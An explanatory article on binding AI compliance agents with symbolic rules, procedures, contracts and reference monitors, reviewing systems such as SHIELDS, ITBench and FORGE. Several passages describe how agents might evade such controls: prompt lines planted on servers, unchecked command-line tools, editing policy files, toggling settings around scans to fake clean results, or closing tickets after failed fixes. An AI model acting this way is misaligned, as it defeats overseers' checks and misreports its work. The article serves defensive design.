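# AI agents for security compliance: binding them with rules, procedures and contracts, and auditing whether they complied

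## What a compliance agent does and what can bind it

Security compliance means making an organisation's computer systems meet stated security requirements and proving to outsiders that they do. The requirements come from laws, standards, customer contracts and the organisation's own policies. Most are broad. A standard may require that only authorised people can administer a server, and somebody then has to turn this into specific settings, such as ones that block remote logins to the all-powerful "root" account, stop ordinary users from reading the file of password hashes, and start the logging service when the machine boots. A list of such required settings is called a *baseline*. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, publishes baselines for the common operating systems.

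A scanner is a program that compares a machine's settings with the baseline and reports each mismatch as a finding. Someone fixes the finding, usually by editing a configuration file or running a command, and scans again to check that the fix worked. In an audit, a person who had no part in the work reads the evidence, which consists of the scan reports, approvals and change records, and gives an opinion on it. Fixing is the risky step. For example, turning off password logins is a standard measure, but it locks out every administrator of a server where none of them has installed a login key.

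People still do most of this work by hand and at intervals. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to test their financial controls every year. *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm Deloitte in which the average compliance programme under that law took about 20,000 hours.

Periodic checking also leaves gaps. *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance* (Dina, 2026) relays an example from the head of Comp AI, which sells compliance software. A firm completes a SOC 2 audit, which examines a service provider's security controls, and two weeks later installs an AI agent that can change permissions. The audit remains valid but does not cover the change.

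Companies already sell AI for this work. Comp AI, which says it has more than 1,000 customers, offers agents that write policies, gather evidence and monitor controls. The startup Petual tests Sarbanes-Oxley controls for more than 50 public companies. In the Deloitte survey, 4% of companies used AI to test controls and 58% planned to.

A *compliance agent*, such as SHIELDS, is an AI system that checks whether systems meet security requirements, and may repair those that don't, without a person approving each step.

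### From model to command

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or restart a server on its own. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called the *harness*. The harness sends the model a text that contains the task, the operator's instructions (the prompt) and a description of the available tools. The model's reply may contain a *tool call*, which is a request that the harness run a command or function with given arguments, such as a scan of the server web-07. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message instead of a tool call. The ordered list of events in one run is its *trace*, which the harness usually records.

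Suppose a company gives an agent of this kind 40 Linux servers to harden, which means tightening their settings until they match the baseline. The agent works overnight, unsupervised. It can save a copy of a server's state, called a snapshot, and roll the server back to it if a fix goes wrong. The company has six rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The agent may act only on servers listed as open for change. | Symbolic rule |
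| R2 | The agent that applies a fix may not certify it. | Symbolic rule |
| R3 | Only the scanner may write scan results. | Symbolic rule |
| R4 | The order is scan, snapshot, fix, rescan. | Procedure |
| R5 | A fix must clear the finding and leave administrators able to log in; otherwise the agent must roll it back. | Contract |
| R6 | The agent must report a failed rollback to the security officer within one hour, unless the company has declared an incident. | Duty |

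A *symbolic rule* is a rule in a formal language that a program evaluates to a definite answer without using a model. A *procedural policy*, such as R4, governs the order of steps. A *contract* states what must hold before and after an operation, and what happens if either condition fails. A *duty* is something the agent must do after a given event. These kinds overlap somewhat, since R4 and R5 can also be written in a formal language. In practice, they differ in how much information a checker needs. For R1 to R3, it needs only the proposed action and some stored facts. For R4 it needs a history of the run, for R5 the state of the server after the fix, and for R6 a clock.

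### Requests and bounds

The easiest way to impose the six rules is to type them into the prompt, which makes a forbidden call less likely but does not prevent it. A language model computes each piece of its output from all the text it is given. The rules are a few lines of that text, alongside thousands of lines of scan output and configuration files, any of which may lead the model to break a rule. An attacker who can write to one of the 40 servers may plant a line there for that purpose. If the model then produces a call to fix a server that is closed for change, the harness runs it like any other call.

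A rule binds an agent when a component other than the model checks every call against the rule before the call takes effect. This design goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that one of them might be hostile and able to write programs. It proposed a *reference monitor*. For a compliance agent, this would be a component outside the agent that checks every action and allows or blocks it. The report required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

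Commercial systems of the time failed. On the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but input and output went through the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

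The same mistakes are easy to make with agents. A harness may check every call to a tool named "apply fix" but also give the model a general command line, where it can do the same things without being checked. If the policy file is on a machine where the agent has administrator rights, the agent can edit the policy. Some designs use a second language model to judge the first one's calls. This may catch many bad calls, but nobody can completely analyse a network with billions of parameters, so the second model does not qualify as a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

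### Lists, roles and trusted programs

To check R1, the monitor needs the proposed call and the list of servers open for change. Suppose the agent requests a fix on db-12, which is not on the list. In ordinary logic, the list proves neither that db-12 is open nor that it is closed. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes the convention that people apply in such cases almost without noticing. Anyone who finds no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that it does not fly that route. Formally, one adds the negation ¬P(c) wherever the database does not prove the positive fact P(c), then answers questions from the enlarged set. A *closed-world policy* likewise treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false, so the monitor blocks the fix on db-12.

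Engineers had arrived at the same default for a different reason. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to base access on permission, never on exclusion, a principle they credited to E. Glaser, who also chaired Anderson's panel. They reasoned that an error in a list of permissions causes a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while an error in a list of prohibitions allows an action that may go unnoticed. They also wanted every access checked and distrusted the stored results of earlier checks. That matters for R1 because the list can change during the night. If an operator closes db-12 at two o'clock, a permission that the monitor stored at one o'clock has to lapse.

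Reiter warned that the convention assumes complete knowledge of the domain. Under R1, a gap in the list causes little more than a delay. But if the rule instead let the agent act on any server without a recorded change freeze, forgetting to record a freeze would give the agent permission to act on that server. The convention can also produce contradictions. If the database records only that web-01 or web-02 is open, and there is no proof for either one, the convention treats both as closed, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are roughly if-then rules whose conclusion is a single fact, so a policy author has good reason to stay within that form.

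R2 is a *role restriction*, a rule limiting what an agent may do by the role it holds, including which roles one agent may not combine. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave such rules a formal shape at the US standards institute NIST. They attached permissions to roles, such as teller or pharmacist, in place of individual people. A role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it may touch. A subject s can execute a transaction t only if s has an active role, that role is one the administrator has authorised for s, and t belongs to the role:

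exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

where AR(s) is the active role of s and TA gives the transactions of a role. The arrow runs one way. Holding the right role is necessary and need not be sufficient, which leaves room for further restrictions.

Separation of duty is a restriction of that sort. The standard example is that no single person should be able to both initiate and authorise a payment. In the static version, nobody can hold both the initiator and authoriser roles, and an administrator can confirm this from the role assignments before anything runs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this might be too rigid for business. Their dynamic version lets one person hold both roles, as long as nobody authorises a payment they initiated. R2 as worded is dynamic, so to enforce it the monitor must keep a record of which agent applied each fix.

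Separation of duty guards against fraud because two people would have to conspire. Separate identities give less protection when software replaces clerks. Two instances of the same model under two account names pass every identity check, but one misleading comment in a configuration file may well mislead them both. Ferraiolo and Kuhn remark that conditions outside the computer determine what needs separating. To apply R2, the company has to decide whether a different agent means a different account, a different model or a human.

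R3 derives from a model that David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987. They argued that military security had focused on who may read data, while businesses care more about who may change it and how. In their model, only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change "constrained" data. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. Other procedures verify that the constrained data are in a valid state. Every transformation procedure must also write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

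An *integrity rule* says which programs or roles may change which data, and under what checks. Under R3, the scan results are the constrained data and the scanner is the only procedure that may write them. Plain file permissions can't express this. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's banking example, a teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who records a correction need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs. The hardening agent has administrator rights and could open the results file and change "fail" to "pass". R3 therefore restricts which program may write the results, regardless of the account's rights. Ferraiolo and Kuhn also showed that their scheme includes the Clark-Wilson triple as a special case if it adds a condition on which procedure may access which object, so a single policy can contain both R2 and R3.

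R3 does not guarantee that the results are true. Without touching the scanner, an agent can get a clean result by changing a setting before the scan and changing it back afterwards.

### Order, and what stopping a run can achieve

Whether R4 allows a fix depends on what came before it, so the monitor needs a memory. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) represents that memory as a security automaton, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and the permitted moves between states. One of the paper's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, and the second has no move for sending. Before each step of the program, the monitor looks for a matching move from the current state. It allows the step if it finds one and stops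 the program otherwise.

An automaton for R4 tracks one server and has four states. It allows only a scan at first, then only a snapshot, then only a fix, and then only a rescan, which returns it to the start. Forty servers need forty copies, and the combined monitor stops the run as soon as any copy rejects a step.

The weak point of R4 is the word "fix". A fix on a Linux server may be an edited file, a package update, a restarted service or a one-line command with side effects, and R4 binds the agent only as far as the monitor classes all of these as fixes. Schneider noted the same limit in his own example, which holds only if the automaton's definition of sending covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system.

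The main result of the paper is a limit on every monitor that follows a run step by step and can stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without reference to other runs that might have happened.
- A violation is final. If a partial run τ breaks the policy, so does every continuation of τ.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

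Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which informally means that some bad thing never happens. A ban on leaking information fails the first condition, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

Part of the R4 automaton falls within this limit. "No fix without a snapshot" is a safety property. "Every fix is followed by a rescan" is not, because an agent that applies a fix and then sits idle has not definitively broken the rule, since it could still rescan later. In Schneider's commercial example, once a customer has paid, an automaton can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Likewise, the monitor can block every other action on a server until the rescan takes place, but it cannot make the agent rescan.

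### Before, after, and when it fails

R5 concerns the state of the server after the fix, so somebody has to test it. This form of rule comes from software engineering. Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg, with no side over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Meyer applied the same kind of terms to software routines. A *precondition* is what the caller must ensure before calling a routine, and a *postcondition* is what the routine must ensure by the time it finishes. A broken precondition is therefore a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

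For the hardening agent, the operation is a fix. Its precondition is an open finding and a recent snapshot, and its postcondition is a rescan without the finding. The other half of R5, that administrators can log in, looks more like what Meyer called an invariant, a condition that holds before every operation and must hold again after it. A routine that fails may try again by another method, or it may go into what Meyer called "organized panic", in which it restores a consistent state, gives up and reports the failure to the caller. It must restore the invariant in both cases, but in a panic it no longer has to meet the postcondition. After a rollback under R5, the finding is back and the administrators can log in, which is the correct outcome. An agent that fails to fix a server and closes the ticket makes the same mistake as Meyer's bad example, a textbook square root routine that met a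 negative number, printed a message and returned as if it had succeeded.

Some of Meyer's advice does not carry over to agents. He opposed testing the same condition on both sides of a call, because redundant tests add complexity, and he saw run-time checks mainly as a debugging aid. That suits a contract between what he called "honest parties", but here the caller is a language model, so the precondition needs checking at every call while the agent is in service. Meyer also foresaw that preconditions become unreliable when several programs run at once. For example, one program may find room in a queue, but another may fill the queue before the first can add its item. Similarly, when two agents work on one server, agent A may take a snapshot before agent B makes a fix, and if A then rolls back to that snapshot, it erases B's fix.

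### The hour after a failed rollback

R6 applies when even the rollback fails. Stopping the agent is then about the worst thing a monitor could do, since a stopped agent sends no report. R6 is a safety property only because it has a deadline, so anyone can see a violation once an hour has passed without a report. If it had no deadline, the report could always still come.

A monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider used a close relative of R6, a guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, to show that some safety properties cannot be enforced. Time keeps passing even after a monitor stops the program. The guarantee becomes enforceable if it counts program steps instead of seconds, but that would not ensure that a report gets made. The monitor would halt the agent before it used up its steps, so the agent would comply with the rule without telling anyone.

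A company that wants the report has to build a mechanism that acts by itself, such as a timer outside the agent that starts at the failed rollback and alerts the security officer if no report has gone out after fifty minutes. Because the timer does more than allow or stop actions, it falls outside the class of mechanisms that Schneider analysed. It also has to look up whether the company has declared an incident. Under a closed-world reading, it treats a missing declaration as no incident, so a gap in the records can lead to an unnecessary report, which is a less serious error than a missing one.

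If the hour still passes without a report, an auditor may be able to establish this later from the trace. To prove that no report was sent, the auditor needs *coverage*, which means that every relevant action appears in the record. Without coverage, a missing entry may only be a logging failure. A *seal*, which is a hash chain or a signature, shows that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that its entries are true. Because the harness usually writes the record, an auditor who doubts the harness will ask for an *independent record*, written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness controls.

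## Agents that repair servers and audit organisations

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the same job as the hardening agent with its 40 servers. It is designed to bring Linux machines into line with the Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), the US Defense Information Systems Agency's baselines for military systems. The agency updates the STIGs every quarter, and an update can undo earlier work. SteelCloud, which sells software for this purpose, estimates that keeping up by hand takes about 16 hours per server each year, or 640 hours for 40 servers.

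Tools for repairing servers automatically existed before language models. OpenSCAP, an open-source scanner, can generate fix scripts for known findings, and projects such as Ansible Lockdown maintain libraries of fixes. But somebody has to write each fix and revise it when the security guide changes, and a script that fails cannot try a different fix. SHIELDS replaces the library with a language model that proposes a fix, runs it, and receives the scanner's result if the fix did not work.

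### One finding, from scan to rescan

SHIELDS connects to the server, runs OpenSCAP and collects the findings. If one finding is that the server accepts remote logins to the root account, the repair is a single line in the configuration file of SSH, the program that handles those logins.

A hard-coded filter first removes any finding that concerns disk partitions or file systems, because a mistake there can destroy data or leave the server unable to boot. A model called the Triage Agent then labels each remaining finding as safe to fix, needing human review, or too dangerous. It must also note whether the repair touches authentication or networking and whether it needs a reboot. Unless the label is "safe", SHIELDS logs the finding as unresolved and moves on.

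A safe finding goes to the Remedy Agent, which can run commands and read and write files on the server. It describes its plan, which two other agents then judge. The Review Agent considers whether the plan would clear the finding, and is prompted to reject only plans that are harmful, create new risks or would fail. The QA Agent looks for wider damage, such as a stopped service. If both approve, the Remedy Agent carries out the plan and OpenSCAP scans again for this one finding. If either agent objects, or the finding is still there, the reasons go into the prompt for the next attempt. SHIELDS gives up after three attempts. At the end, it turns the successful fixes into a playbook for Ansible, a tool that runs scripted changes on many machines, so administrators can apply them elsewhere without a model.

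Only the partition filter, the OpenSCAP scans and the limit on attempts are fixed code. A language model produces the triage label, the review and the QA verdict, and in the tests a single model filled all four roles. Reviewers can delay a fix but can't block it, because the Remedy Agent's prompt instructs the agent to proceed with its best plan after three rejections. The prompt is also the only protection against locking out the administrators, which it forbids in one line. This is a real danger for the root-login finding, because if SHIELDS itself logs in as root, the correct repair locks it out.

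It is unclear whether the QA Agent runs before or after a repair. In the main description, it judges a plan before it is carried out. But its prompt includes an instruction to verify that a repair did no serious harm and a command for checking that services still run, which make sense only after a repair.

The fixed code binds the agent, but it covers little. The filter controls which findings reach the Remedy Agent but not which commands the agent runs, so the agent could still reformat a disk while working on the login finding. The rescan is more useful, because a finding counts as fixed only if OpenSCAP no longer reports it, regardless of what the agent concludes. But the rescan comes after the change and tests only one setting, so a server can pass it even if nobody can log in any more. R5 would require a rollback at that point, and Hamara and colleagues list a formal rollback system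 as future work. In their experiments, every run started from a clean snapshot of a virtual machine, so a broken server did no lasting harm.

### How much it fixed

Hamara and colleagues set up three virtual machines running Rocky Linux 9, a free distribution based on Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and ran SHIELDS on each with six models. The table shows the findings SHIELDS had fixed after three passes.

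| Model | Parameters (billions) | Small machine | Medium machine | Large machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 32 of 60 (53%) | 110 of 150 (73%) |
| Mercury 2 | 117 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | 108 of 150 (72%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 5 of 18 (28%) | 24 of 62 (39%) | 89 of 150 (59%) |
| Gemma 4 | 25 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 26 of 60 (43%) | 48 of 150 (32%) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 18 of 59 (31%) | 39 of 150 (26%) |
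| Trinity Large | 398 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 22 of 61 (36%) | 37 of 150 (25%) |

The headline figure of 73% is the best of these 18 results. On the small machine, every model fixed less than 40% of the findings. Hamara and colleagues suspect that all three machines share a core of hard findings and that the large one adds many easy ones, such as wrong file permissions and outdated packages. If so, the 73% depends a good deal on how many of the findings were easy.

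The counts are somewhat unreliable. The paper's text describes the machines as having roughly 25, 80 and 250 findings, far more than the results show. The count for the small machine also ranges from 11 to 18, although every run began from the same image. The paper reports only one result per combination, and with a dozen findings, one extra fix moves the rate by about eight percentage points, so results on the small machine barely distinguish the models.

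Even the best run left 40 findings open. The results don't separate the findings the Triage Agent declined to touch, which may have been the right decision, from those the Remedy Agent tried and failed to fix. They also count only cleared findings, so a fix that broke something else still counts as a success. Nobody ran the older fix scripts on the same machines, so we don't know whether they would have cleared more or fewer than 110 findings.

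Most fixes came on the first pass, and in early trials a fourth and fifth pass usually added nothing. Nemotron 3 Super was an exception, as its total on the large machine rose from 10 to 25 to 39 and was still rising when it reached the limit.

Size does not explain the differences between models. Trinity Large has almost twenty times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but fixed fewer than half as many findings on the large machine. In gpt-oss, the only family tested at two sizes, the larger model did better on all three machines. Hamara and colleagues think that skill with tools matters more than size, because the Remedy Agent must collect a lot of information about a server before repairing it. That is plausible, but they did not measure tool use separately. A competent repairer may also score low if the same model reviews its plans too cautiously and blocks good ones. The paper acknowledges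 that such interactions may have affected the scores.

### When no scanner can decide

A scanner such as OpenSCAP can check whether a server accepts root logins, but an auditor has to judge from documents whether a company has a workable backup plan. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a method for such audits, IT-Grundschutz, which has more than 7,500 individual requirements. Demand for it is growing because the European Union's NIS-2 directive extended security duties from a few operators of critical infrastructure to thousands of small and medium-sized companies. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) tests how much of the audit work a group of agents can take over.

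A Grundschutz audit proceeds in stages. The auditor lists the company's assets, from business processes and rooms to laptops, and records which depend on which. The auditor then rates how much protection each asset needs and assigns standard modules to it. A Unix web server, for example, gets the modules for servers in general, for Unix servers and for web servers. Each module contains requirements, and the auditor finally checks whether the company meets each one fully, partly or not at all, or does not need to meet it. Mistakes in one stage carry over into later ones, so if a server is missing from the first list, no later stage will produce requirements for it.

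The agents get the rules from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them, which GPT-4.1 built from the Grundschutz texts and the company's documents. They can search it by meaning or by exact wording, and the exact search helps with requirement numbers. The system also checks the agents' inferences against the graph. If an agent infers from a description that an application stores its data on the central file server, the system accepts the link only if that server is in the graph. This catches invented servers but not invented links between real items, and the graph may itself contain errors because a model built it.

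Fixed code assigns most of the protection ratings. An agent rates the business processes as "normal", "high" or "very high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the code uses these ratings to rate everything else. A server inherits the highest rating among the processes that depend on it. It may get a higher rating if many things would fail with it, or a lower one if it handles only the harmless part of a critical process. Where these rules disagree, the highest rating applies. Taken literally, this cancels every reduction, because the inherited rating is always higher than the reduced one.

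Muth and Margraf tested the agents on RecPlast, a fictional manufacturer from a worked example by the BSI. Experts have already completed its audit, which provides an answer key with 134 assets, 881 dependencies and 3,497 requirements. The agents ran on five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 Haiku and gpt-oss-120b. The researchers scored each stage separately so that early mistakes would not lower the scores of later stages.

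Every model found fewer than 60% of the assets. Claude 4.5 Haiku found the most, 75, but it listed 188 in total. Muth and Margraf traced every extra item to the company's documents, and an auditor they interviewed welcomed the extras because people tend to overlook things like internet-connected vacuum cleaners. Haiku also found 70% of the real dependencies, but only 44% of those it reported were correct. The models often added links that are typical of computer systems in general, such as one between a web server and a certain type of database, but that had no basis in the documents. Checking that both ends of a link exist in the graph would not catch this error.

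The models gave hardly any asset a protection rating of "normal". For availability, 60 assets should have been rated "normal", but the models rated nearly everything "very high". Ratings that are too high waste money but do little harm to security. GPT-4.1 also gave 23 ratings that were too low, which is dangerous. Even when the inheritance code applies its rules perfectly, it can spread a wrong estimate for one business process to every machine that supports it. The models did somewhat better at assigning modules. Haiku made 102 of the 137 correct assignments, but also 162 wrong ones.

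The final check had the worst results. GPT-4.1 agreed with the answer key on 32% of the requirements, GPT-4o mini on 21% and gpt-oss-120b on 19%. The company, RecPlast, meets 2,854 requirements in full and fails only 97, but GPT-4.1 marked 1,634 as failed. A program that answered "yes" every time would have scored 82% while missing every failure.

Muth and Margraf conclude that the models find the relevant passages but cannot tell a document that mentions a measure from one that proves the company has carried it out. The test may be partly at fault. The answer key records what RecPlast has done, and if the company's documents do not prove all of it, a strict human reader would also have answered "no" in many cases. Their broader conclusion, that language models cannot serve as autonomous judges of compliance, goes further than the evidence, because the models tested were mostly small or inexpensive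 and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when the study appeared. The resulting advice, to have agents collect assets and candidate evidence and a person judge compliance, is still reasonable.

An auditor would also want to know whether a second run gives the same answer. Muth and Margraf reported no repeated runs in the RecPlast study, but a month later they ran a different system five times for *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026). GPT-4.1 listed the equipment in a written description of a fictional water utility. Fixed code then looked up each item's known vulnerabilities in official databases, and the model helped with some of the later sorting. The equipment list was identical in all five runs. Together, the runs found 397 different vulnerabilities, of which 352 appeared every time. On average, 95% of the vulnerabilities found in either of two runs appeared in both. All of the variation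 came from the stages that use a model.

That is good agreement, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. All five lists included a Windows machine of unknown version that the utility does not have, so repeating the run would not have revealed the error.

### A second model as critic

Another way to catch mistakes is to have one agent criticise another. Chatzimiltis, Boloursaz Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for 6G*, propose this for mobile radio networks, whose equipment must follow security standards that fill thousands of pages and keep changing. An assessment agent compares a configuration file with the relevant passages and writes a corrected version if it finds a violation. A "Reflection Agent" criticises the result, and the first agent revises it. If the two still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the system can keep the last verified compliant state and hand the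 case to a third agent or a person.

This is a sensible way to fail, much like Meyer's organised panic, because a dispute leaves the network unchanged. Agreement is riskier because the approval comes from two language models, and if both make the same mistake, the software applies the faulty configuration. Chatzimiltis and colleagues therefore want people to approve changes until operators have reason to trust the system.

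Their prototype only judged files and did not touch a network. It assessed four configuration files three times each with three models. The best combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash with an extra agent that wrote the search queries, was right in ten of twelve assessments, an accuracy of 0.83. The same model scored 0.67 without access to the standards, and only 0.17 when it had access but wrote its own queries, presumably because of irrelevant passages in the search results. With so few files, these figures are only a first indication. The agents also sometimes identified a real violation but cited the wrong specification for it, which would be a problem in an audit.

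A more serious gap is that the prompts instruct both agents to judge only what is written in the file and never to fail a file because something is missing, even encryption. A configuration that omits encryption can therefore count as compliant, whereas a closed-world policy would reject it.

### Letting the model write the check

IBM's compliance agent uses a model to write a program that gives the verdict, whereas in the Grundschutz and radio systems the model gives each verdict itself. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presents the agent together with a benchmark for automated IT work, in which 50 of the 94 tasks concern compliance. The agent receives a requirement in ordinary English from the Center for Internet Security's baselines. It writes code to collect the evidence and code to evaluate it, runs both, and reports whether the system complies.

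Watanabe, Yanagawa and colleagues (2025) explain in *ITBench, Part 3* that the tools depend on the system. For a Linux server, the agent writes an Ansible playbook to fetch the settings and a policy to compare them with the requirement. It writes the policy in Rego, the language of the rule engine Open Policy Agent. For Kubernetes, which runs applications in isolated containers across many machines, the agent can write a policy for Kyverno, a rule engine made for that system. In the hardest tasks, the agent must update an existing Kyverno policy after the requirement has changed.

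Once the code exists, the rule engine reaches its verdict without a model, so the same settings always get the same verdict. A person can also read the policy before anyone relies on it. But if the agent misreads the requirement, the engine will apply the wrong rule to all 40 servers every night until someone corrects it. Translating written policy into access rules carries the same risk.

Jha and colleagues tested the agent with eight models, giving each one eight attempts at every task. They planted misconfigurations at random, so that the agent had to recognise both compliant and non-compliant systems. GPT-4o mini did best overall, with 25.2% of attempts correct, followed by GPT-4o with 24.7%. GPT-4o scored 40% on the simplest Kyverno tasks and 18% on the policy updates. On the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 tasks, which are the closest to the hardening example, GPT-4o mini scored 30% and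 the larger GPT-4o scored 8%.

Repeated attempts at the same task often produced different results. Jha and colleagues describe this in most detail for a related agent that diagnoses outages. With GPT-4o, it found the cause of one fault in eight of ten runs and the cause of another in one of ten. They observed the same kind of variation in the compliance tasks.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Watanabe and colleagues report that the agent improved significantly after IBM rewrote its prompts in a more structured form. A newer edition of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), has so far tested models only on diagnosing outages. Claude Opus 4.7 led that test in May 2026 with 47%. The benchmark's makers plan to add the compliance tasks later.

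### A common format for the evidence

OpenSCAP, Kyverno and a Grundschutz auditor all produce statements about whether a system meets a requirement, and each uses a different format. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed, gives them a common one. It does not check anything itself. It defines a set of documents that programs can read, and that refer to each other by identifiers. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, list six kinds:

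- A *catalog* contains controls, which are individual security requirements.
- A *profile* selects the controls that apply in a particular case, such as a company's Linux servers.
- A *component definition* describes how a product or tool implements certain controls.
- An *assessment plan* sets out what the assessor will test, when, and against which criteria.
- *Assessment results* record the outcome.
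- A *plan of action and milestones* tracks the repair of whatever failed.

The water utility study also uses a *system security plan*, which describes one particular system, its boundaries and the state of its controls.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues show how these documents record a failure. In their example, a control limits how unequally a credit scoring model may treat age groups. It requires a ratio above 0.50, and the measured ratio was 0.286. The software wrote an observation with the measurement and a finding that the model did not satisfy the control. It then added a risk, with the measured value and the threshold, and opened an item in the plan of action. The developers' first correction dealt only with gender, so the age problem remained. A later reader can trace the open item back to the measurement.

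IBM's agent reads and writes OSCAL. *OSCAL-based AI-augmented CISO Agent* (Sailer, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, shows it reading a component definition that links a control to a rule about SSH connections. It then runs its check and returns assessment results under the same rule identifier. If the hardening agent did this for all 40 servers, a simple program could list every control for which some server has no result, or compare tonight's results with last month's. With scan reports in several formats, a person would have to do that by hand.

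Regulators have started to rely on OSCAL. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires it. In September 2025 the BSI released the requirements of Grundschutz++, the successor to the current Grundschutz, as OSCAL catalogs. These are still a preview, with a final version due by the end of 2026, and nobody can be certified against them yet.

OSCAL makes evidence easier to find and compare, but it does not ensure that the evidence is true. A finding that web-07 refuses root logins describes the server at the time of the scan. It does not show whether the agent took a snapshot before the fix, as R4 requires. Programs can also test an OSCAL file against NIST's official schema, but this only establishes that the required fields are present and correctly formatted. Muth and Margraf treat a pass as confirmation that a file is ready for audit, but their own results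 give good reason to doubt this. The assessment report on the water utility passed in all five runs, even though it contained 30 vulnerabilities of the Windows machine that does not exist. The vulnerabilities themselves were genuine and had the correct official numbers. Someone who works at the plant could have struck the machine off the equipment list at once, and Muth and Margraf suggest having a person review that list before the rest of the pipeline runs.

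## FORGE: logical rules over everything that led to an action

In SHIELDS, a rescan catches failed fixes, but no fixed code examines the commands that the repairing agent runs. FORGE examines every action before it takes effect. It is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, and its rules can refer to everything that led to the action, including the work of other agents. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) first presented the system as PCAS in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*. They renamed it FORGE in a later version of the paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which adds much larger tests.

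The original title describes how developers use FORGE. They supply an existing agent program and a policy, and the compiler produces the same program with the monitor built in, so they do not have to redesign the agent.

### The event graph

FORGE records a run as a set of events, each of which is a message, a tool call or the result of a tool call. Whenever an agent produces a new event, FORGE draws an edge to it from the events that informed it. Usually the edge comes from the latest message in the agent's conversation, which already has edges from earlier messages. Event x *happens before* event y if a chain of edges leads from x to y. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced this relation for networks of computers. It differs from clock time because two events with no chain between them have no order, even if one took place an hour earlier.

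Suppose agent A reads the password hashes on web-07, and a minute later agent B emails a supplier. If both agents share one log, a rule against sending email after reading secrets would block B's email even if B never received the hashes. If each agent has its own log and A passes the hashes to B in a message, B's log contains no read, so the rule allows the email. In the event graph, a chain leads from the read to the email only if A sent B something in between.

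When an agent proposes an action, FORGE intercepts it, confirms the agent's identity and looks up every event that happens before the action. These events form the action's *backward slice*. FORGE turns them into facts, and a policy engine applies the rules to those facts and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the action runs and its result becomes a new event. If it is "deny", the action does not run and the agent receives the reason, often with a suggestion such as running a scan first.

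### How to read a rule

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. A Datalog fact, such as Open(web-07), records that a named thing has a property. A rule derives new facts from existing ones. In a rule, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and single lowercase letters are variables.

One of the policies that Palumbo and colleagues tested stops an agent from sending out secrets after it has read text that an attacker may have written. In simplified form it looks like this:

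```
Untrusted(e) :- ReadsOutsideFile(e).
Untrusted(e) :- Edge(d, e), Untrusted(d).

Secret(e) :- ReadsSecretFile(e).
Secret(e) :- Edge(d, e), Secret(d).

Deny(a) :- ExternalEmail(a), Current(e), Untrusted(e), Secret(e).
```

The first line labels an event as untrusted if it reads a file from outside the company. The next line labels event e as untrusted if an edge leads to e from an untrusted event d. This rule is recursive because the same property appears on both sides of the "if". Suppose event 1 reads an outside file, and edges lead from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. The engine first derives Untrusted(1). It then applies the recursive rule with d = 1 and e = 2 to derive Untrusted(2), and again with d = 2 and e = 3 to derive Untrusted(3). The engine keeps applying the rules until it can't derive anything new.

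The rules for Secret work the same way. In the last line, Current(e) means that e is the event from which the agent is acting. The rule blocks an email to an outsider only if that event has both labels. An agent that has read only secrets, or only outside files, can still email a supplier.

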